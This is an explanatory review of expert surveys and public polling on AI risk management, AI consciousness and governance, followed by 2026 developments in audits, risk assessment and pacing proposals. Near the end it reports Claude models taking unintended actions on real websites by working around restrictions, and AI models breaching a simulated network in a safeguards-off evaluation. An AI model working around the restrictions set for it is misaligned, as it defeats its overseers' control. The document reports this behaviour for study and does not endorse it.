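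Agreement was lower when the statements named particular restrictions. While 98% wanted appropriate safety restrictions, 84% agreed that labs should not release powerful models as open source unless they can show that this is sufficiently safe. Only 76% agreed that labs should "strongly consider" offering powerful models solely through an interface that the company controls, even though a lab could follow that advice without committing to much. The team suspected that support for specific deployment strategies was lower because the statements were still too general and the right choice depends on circumstances.

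The statements also gave no dates. The team pointed out that one respondent may have read "should" as meaning now and another as meaning when AGI is close. Both could strongly agree that labs need security as strong as an intelligence agency's but disagree about whether to spend the money this year.

The evaluation also questioned the paper's conclusion that labs need to improve their risk management. Schuett and colleagues asked experts what labs should do, not what they were doing, so the answers alone can't reveal a shortfall. Their evidence of what labs were doing came from their own search of public documents, which could easily have missed private practices.

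### Later expert surveys

Reinstein called for a follow-up that took more care over the sample and the questions. A survey on a closely related subject, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues), had already appeared in November 2024, with Dreksler as fourth author. It covered the large-scale risks of AI models that can perform many different tasks, whether or not anyone ever builds AGI. Risto Uuk, who led the survey, works at the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the March 2023 pause letter.

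The team approached 303 experts and 76 (25%) replied. Only 7.9% of respondents came from industry, compared with 49% from AGI labs in 2023. Many had specialist knowledge of one of four areas of harm: critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

Uuk and colleagues also asked questions that were harder to agree with automatically. They asked whether each of 27 measures would reduce the risk in each area and whether it was technically feasible, rather than only whether companies should do it. They also asked which combination of measures people would choose. Three measures stood out: third-party audits before deployment, risk assessments before deployment, and the reporting of safety incidents together with the sharing of security information. More than 60% of respondents thought each of these effective in all four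 areas.

Audits and risk assessments came near the top in both surveys, even though company staff made up half of one group and less than a tenth of the other, so their high ranking in 2023 is less likely to have depended on which lab employees responded. Agreeing that a company should have an audit is easier than believing that the audit would reduce discrimination, for example, so the drop from 98% to figures that start at 60% does not mean that support fell. The newer survey still relied on experts whom the researchers had picked and who chose to reply. A technically feasible measure can also cost more than a company is willing to pay.

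Schuett has since run a larger survey, without Dreksler, on when a model is dangerous enough to call for extra precautions, which the 2023 statements left vague. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the responses of 166 experts to 98 statements, collected between August and October 2024. The experts generally agreed that several parties should set such thresholds and that different types of threshold should serve different purposes. They disagreed about what role to give training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model.

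## From 2024 to 2026: AI consciousness, a review of polling, and company practice

In May 2024 Dreksler and her colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about whether AI systems could have experiences of their own (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*). The typical respondent in each group thought that no AI system had such experiences yet but that one probably would by 2100. Dreksler managed the project and worked on its design, fieldwork and analysis. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, proposed the idea, and David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, helped design the survey. The team revised the paper in November 2026 but had not yet published it in a journal.

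### Who answered

The team emailed 10,550 randomly chosen people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. Of the 9,407 who received the email, 6.2% answered at least the first question, compared with 17% for GovAI's 2019 survey. The invitation offered the equivalent of $50 and said only that the survey was about AI, so people could not volunteer because of an interest in consciousness. But 80 of the 582 respondents did not finish, and some may have left when they saw the topic. Only 17.5% of respondents worked in industry, so the results are weak evidence about the people who build the most advanced models.

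The team recruited its public sample through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched it to the population on sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. It did not match on education, and about 57% of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, well above the national share. Respondents were also unusually familiar with AI. Only 10.5% had never used a tool such as ChatGPT, whereas a Pew Research Center poll that February found that 23% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. The team's question also covered several other tools, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

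### Two ways of asking when

The questionnaire defined subjective experience as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling. Half of the respondents gave the probability that an AI system with this ability would exist in 2024, 2034 and 2100. The other half named the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The table gives the median answers.

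| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Probability in 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Probability in 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year of 10% probability | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year of 50% probability | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year of 90% probability | 2100 | 2075 |

Researchers who gave probabilities for set years put the chance of AI having subjective experience by 2100 at 70%, while those who named years for set probabilities put it at 90%. In GovAI's 2019 survey, people who named years also expected human-level AI sooner than those who gave probabilities.

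Another problem with the question about years was that respondents could not answer "never". Someone who sees a 25% chance that AI will never have subjective experience cannot name a year in which it becomes 90% likely, because the probability they assign never rises above 75%. The team separately asked everyone how likely "never" was, and the public's median answer was 25%. If the two halves of the sample held similar views, at least half of the people who named years had no truthful answer to the 90% question, and their median should have been "never" instead of 2075.

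The researchers' median estimate for the chance of "never" was 10%, so their date of 2100 is doubtful for the same reason. The 50% dates are more reliable, but at least a quarter of the public put the chance of "never" at 70% or more, so they had no valid 50% date to give either. The team also discarded any year from 9999 onwards, which some sceptics may have typed to mean "never".

The probabilities are therefore the better guide, although researchers disagreed widely. For 2100, the middle half of their estimates ranged from 30% to 95%. The median researcher gave a 25% probability of AI consciousness within ten years and 70% by 2100. The book *AI and Consciousness* misreports these figures as the percentages of researchers who expect it within those periods.

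### Safeguards, rights and duties

Each respondent rated seven of fourteen statements about risks and policy. Among researchers, 68% agreed that developers should implement safeguards now against the risks of AI with subjective experience, as did 85% of the public. But 50% of researchers and 60% of the public agreed that developers should do so only once such systems exist or soon will, "but not before". The public's agreement with these contradictory statements totals 145%, which suggests acquiescence bias, though some people may have overlooked the condition. Firm public support for acting now is therefore probably lower than 85%. The answers to a third statement are clearer, because people had to disagree with it to support safeguards. About 77% of researchers and 80% of the public disagreed that developers should never implement any.

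The groups differed more over whether to build such systems. Among researchers, 17% agreed that developers should never build them, compared with 41% of the public. Researchers were also less likely to want governments to regulate them now (41%, compared with 66% of the public). Dreksler and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether people who favoured these measures wanted to protect humans, AI systems or both.

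The team also asked how people should treat an AI system if they were confident that it had subjective experience.

| The AI system should... | AI researchers who agreed | US public who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Have a responsibility to treat all other beings well | 81% | 85% |
| Be held accountable for its actions | 74% | 77% |
| Have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 57% | 48% |
| Have some civil and political rights | 29% | 36% |
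| Be free to act without others' control | 29% | 33% |

Both groups were more willing to give AI systems duties than rights. Among researchers, 74% would hold such a system accountable and 57% opposed giving it freedom from control, so at least 31% held both views. The two are hard to defend together, because people usually excuse someone who acted under another's control.

Members of the public were also more likely than researchers to rate what an AI system says about itself as very or extremely important for determining whether it has subjective experience (48% versus 34%). And 68% of the public, compared with 43% of researchers, thought that an AI system would need subjective experience to match a skilled therapist. People who believe this and then find a chatbot's support as good as a therapist's may conclude that the chatbot has feelings.

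### The 2025 review of polling

In January 2025 Dreksler and five co-authors published *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a research review that focuses on the United States and the United Kingdom. They based their conclusions about public opinion on a wide reading of academic papers and polls, but they did not search systematically and may have missed some studies. Their statistics on how pollsters work come from AI SHARE, a database of 1,872 survey questions from 218 studies published between 2014 and 2023, which a team led from Purdue University had collected systematically.

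They found that people in both countries may lean towards concern about AI, though many have mixed feelings. In October 2023, 49% of Americans thought AI had more risks than benefits and 34% thought the reverse. The British figures were 48% and 38%. But the result depends heavily on the question. In one British survey in May 2023, which used a scale from 0 to 10, 41% expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 27% a negative one. In another that month, 35% were pessimistic and 19% optimistic.

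People also worried more about employment in general than about their own jobs. In May 2023, for example, 64% of British adults expected robotics and AI to cause a net loss of jobs, but only 14% worried about their own current job, according to *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a shorter article for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. But personal worry was rising. By early 2025, 28% of British adults worried that their type of work would be automated in their lifetime, up from 18% in 2019. In the United States the figure was 31%, up from 23% in 2021.

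Most people wanted AI to be regulated but doubted the likely regulators. Between 2020 and 2022, support for regulation rose from 57% to 66% in the United States and from 66% to 80% in the United Kingdom. Yet in May 2023 only 18% of British adults were confident that technology companies would develop AI responsibly, and 69% had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate it. The review also cites a 2021 American study in which far fewer people supported government regulation than careful management, which is another reason not to read support for careful management as support for new laws.

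The database revealed weaknesses in how researchers collected such figures. Of 112 studies, 43% recruited people online without quotas or weighting, and only 18% used probability samples, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Just 11% of questions let people answer "I don't know", and 17% of publications included their raw data. About three-quarters of the questions went solely to people in the Global North. Dreksler and her co-authors added that polls rarely mention a policy's drawbacks or ask how much AI matters to people compared with other political issues.

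They advised governments and other funders to pay for long-running surveys that repeat the same questions. They argued that researchers should test whether their questions measure what they intend, combine several questions into one index and share their data. They also urged readers to look at the full range of answers. In one British survey, 43% of people thought that AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% thought the risks were greater and 14% thought the benefits were greater. The last two figures alone would suggest a pessimistic public.

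Pew had been asking Americans the same question about AI every year since 2021, so the review overstated the gap in polling when it said that, to its authors' knowledge, no survey tracked American attitudes to AI over time. The Brookings article made the narrower and more defensible claim that the United States had no comprehensive, long-running tracker.

### How the findings compare with polls from 2026

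Pew asks Americans each year whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% through 2026. That stability, during three years in which AI improved enormously, counts against the Brookings article's suggestion that the jump between 2022 and 2023 reflected growing wariness as AI became more capable. Young adults did become more concerned, but this doesn't show in the national total.

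The review's overall description still fits. In 2026, 37% of Americans were equally concerned and excited, and only 9% were more excited than concerned.

The review's finding that people are pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs in general also appears to hold well beyond the two countries it concentrated on. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Silver, Wike and colleagues, 2026) reports similar pessimism in a Pew survey of 37 countries, though it does not test whether people remain less worried about their own jobs.

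The review also concluded that people judge AI by what it is used for. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 and found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. People were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding on insurance claims. Deciding on claims is an administrative task, so the division is not simply between medical and administrative uses, and people may object most when AI can refuse them something.

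### Dreksler's move to risk management

Dreksler works on GovAI's risk management team, where she studies how AI companies control the dangers of their most advanced models and how outsiders can check what the companies tell them. Two papers she co-wrote consider how the kind of outside checks that experts endorsed in the 2023 survey might work.

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), whose first author is Aidan Homewood, is about reviews in which an independent organisation checks whether an AI company follows its own policy for managing severe risks. For example, if the policy requires the company to test before each release whether a model can help with biological weapons, the reviewer could ask for the test records. Such reviews can reassure outsiders, but they cost money and expose sensitive information, and a company with a weak policy could pass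 easily.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), whose first author is Miles Brundage, proposes a broader check, which GovAI summarises as a plan for outsiders to rigorously verify companies' safety and security claims. Auditors would also judge companies against relevant standards, which addresses the problem of the weak policy. The paper describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would work even if a company tried to deceive the auditor.

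A third paper, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examines companies' growing use of "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline. OpenAI's safety policy of April 2025, for instance, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This makes some sense, since withholding a model achieves little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere.

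But the baseline can move. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1% and each new model adds half a percentage point. If every company counts its rivals' models as part of the baseline, each can call its own contribution small, even though the chance rises to 4% after six releases.

### Three practices since the expert survey

Several practices from the 2023 survey had become political issues by December 2026. There is no evidence that the survey caused this, and some of the ideas, such as outside audits, were already being discussed when the experts answered.

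**Third-party audits.** On 29 September 2026, several AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House then said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have those standards to apply. Hiring an auditor is also a weaker commitment than having powerful models audited before deployment, which 98% of the experts supported.

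METR, an independent evaluator, used internal data from Anthropic to study how fast the company's models were improving. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust, although METR itself could see the evidence.

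**Risk assessment of internal deployments.** The 2023 survey also asked whether companies should assess the risks before using a model internally, such as for writing code, much as they would before a public release. California made part of this idea law in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act required large developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and to send the state summaries of any such assessments.

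In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction. It judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Risk assessments can be wrong. In November 2026, METR reviewed the risk report Anthropic had published in August and concluded that it understated how much the company's AI progress was accelerating.

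Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stricter rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He called for laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing, and for a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would restrict the company's internal use of the model, even if it never releases it.

In 2023, only 57% of the experts surveyed agreed that companies should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The 2023 statement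 compared new models with existing ones and concerned only their deployment.

Companies would also need an agreed way to measure capability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), publishing the company's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it.

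These are proposals, and the companies' models have kept making large advances. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported one in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026). Both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The attack was easier than it would normally be because the models' safeguards were switched off and nobody was defending the network. At Anthropic, METR estimated that models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.
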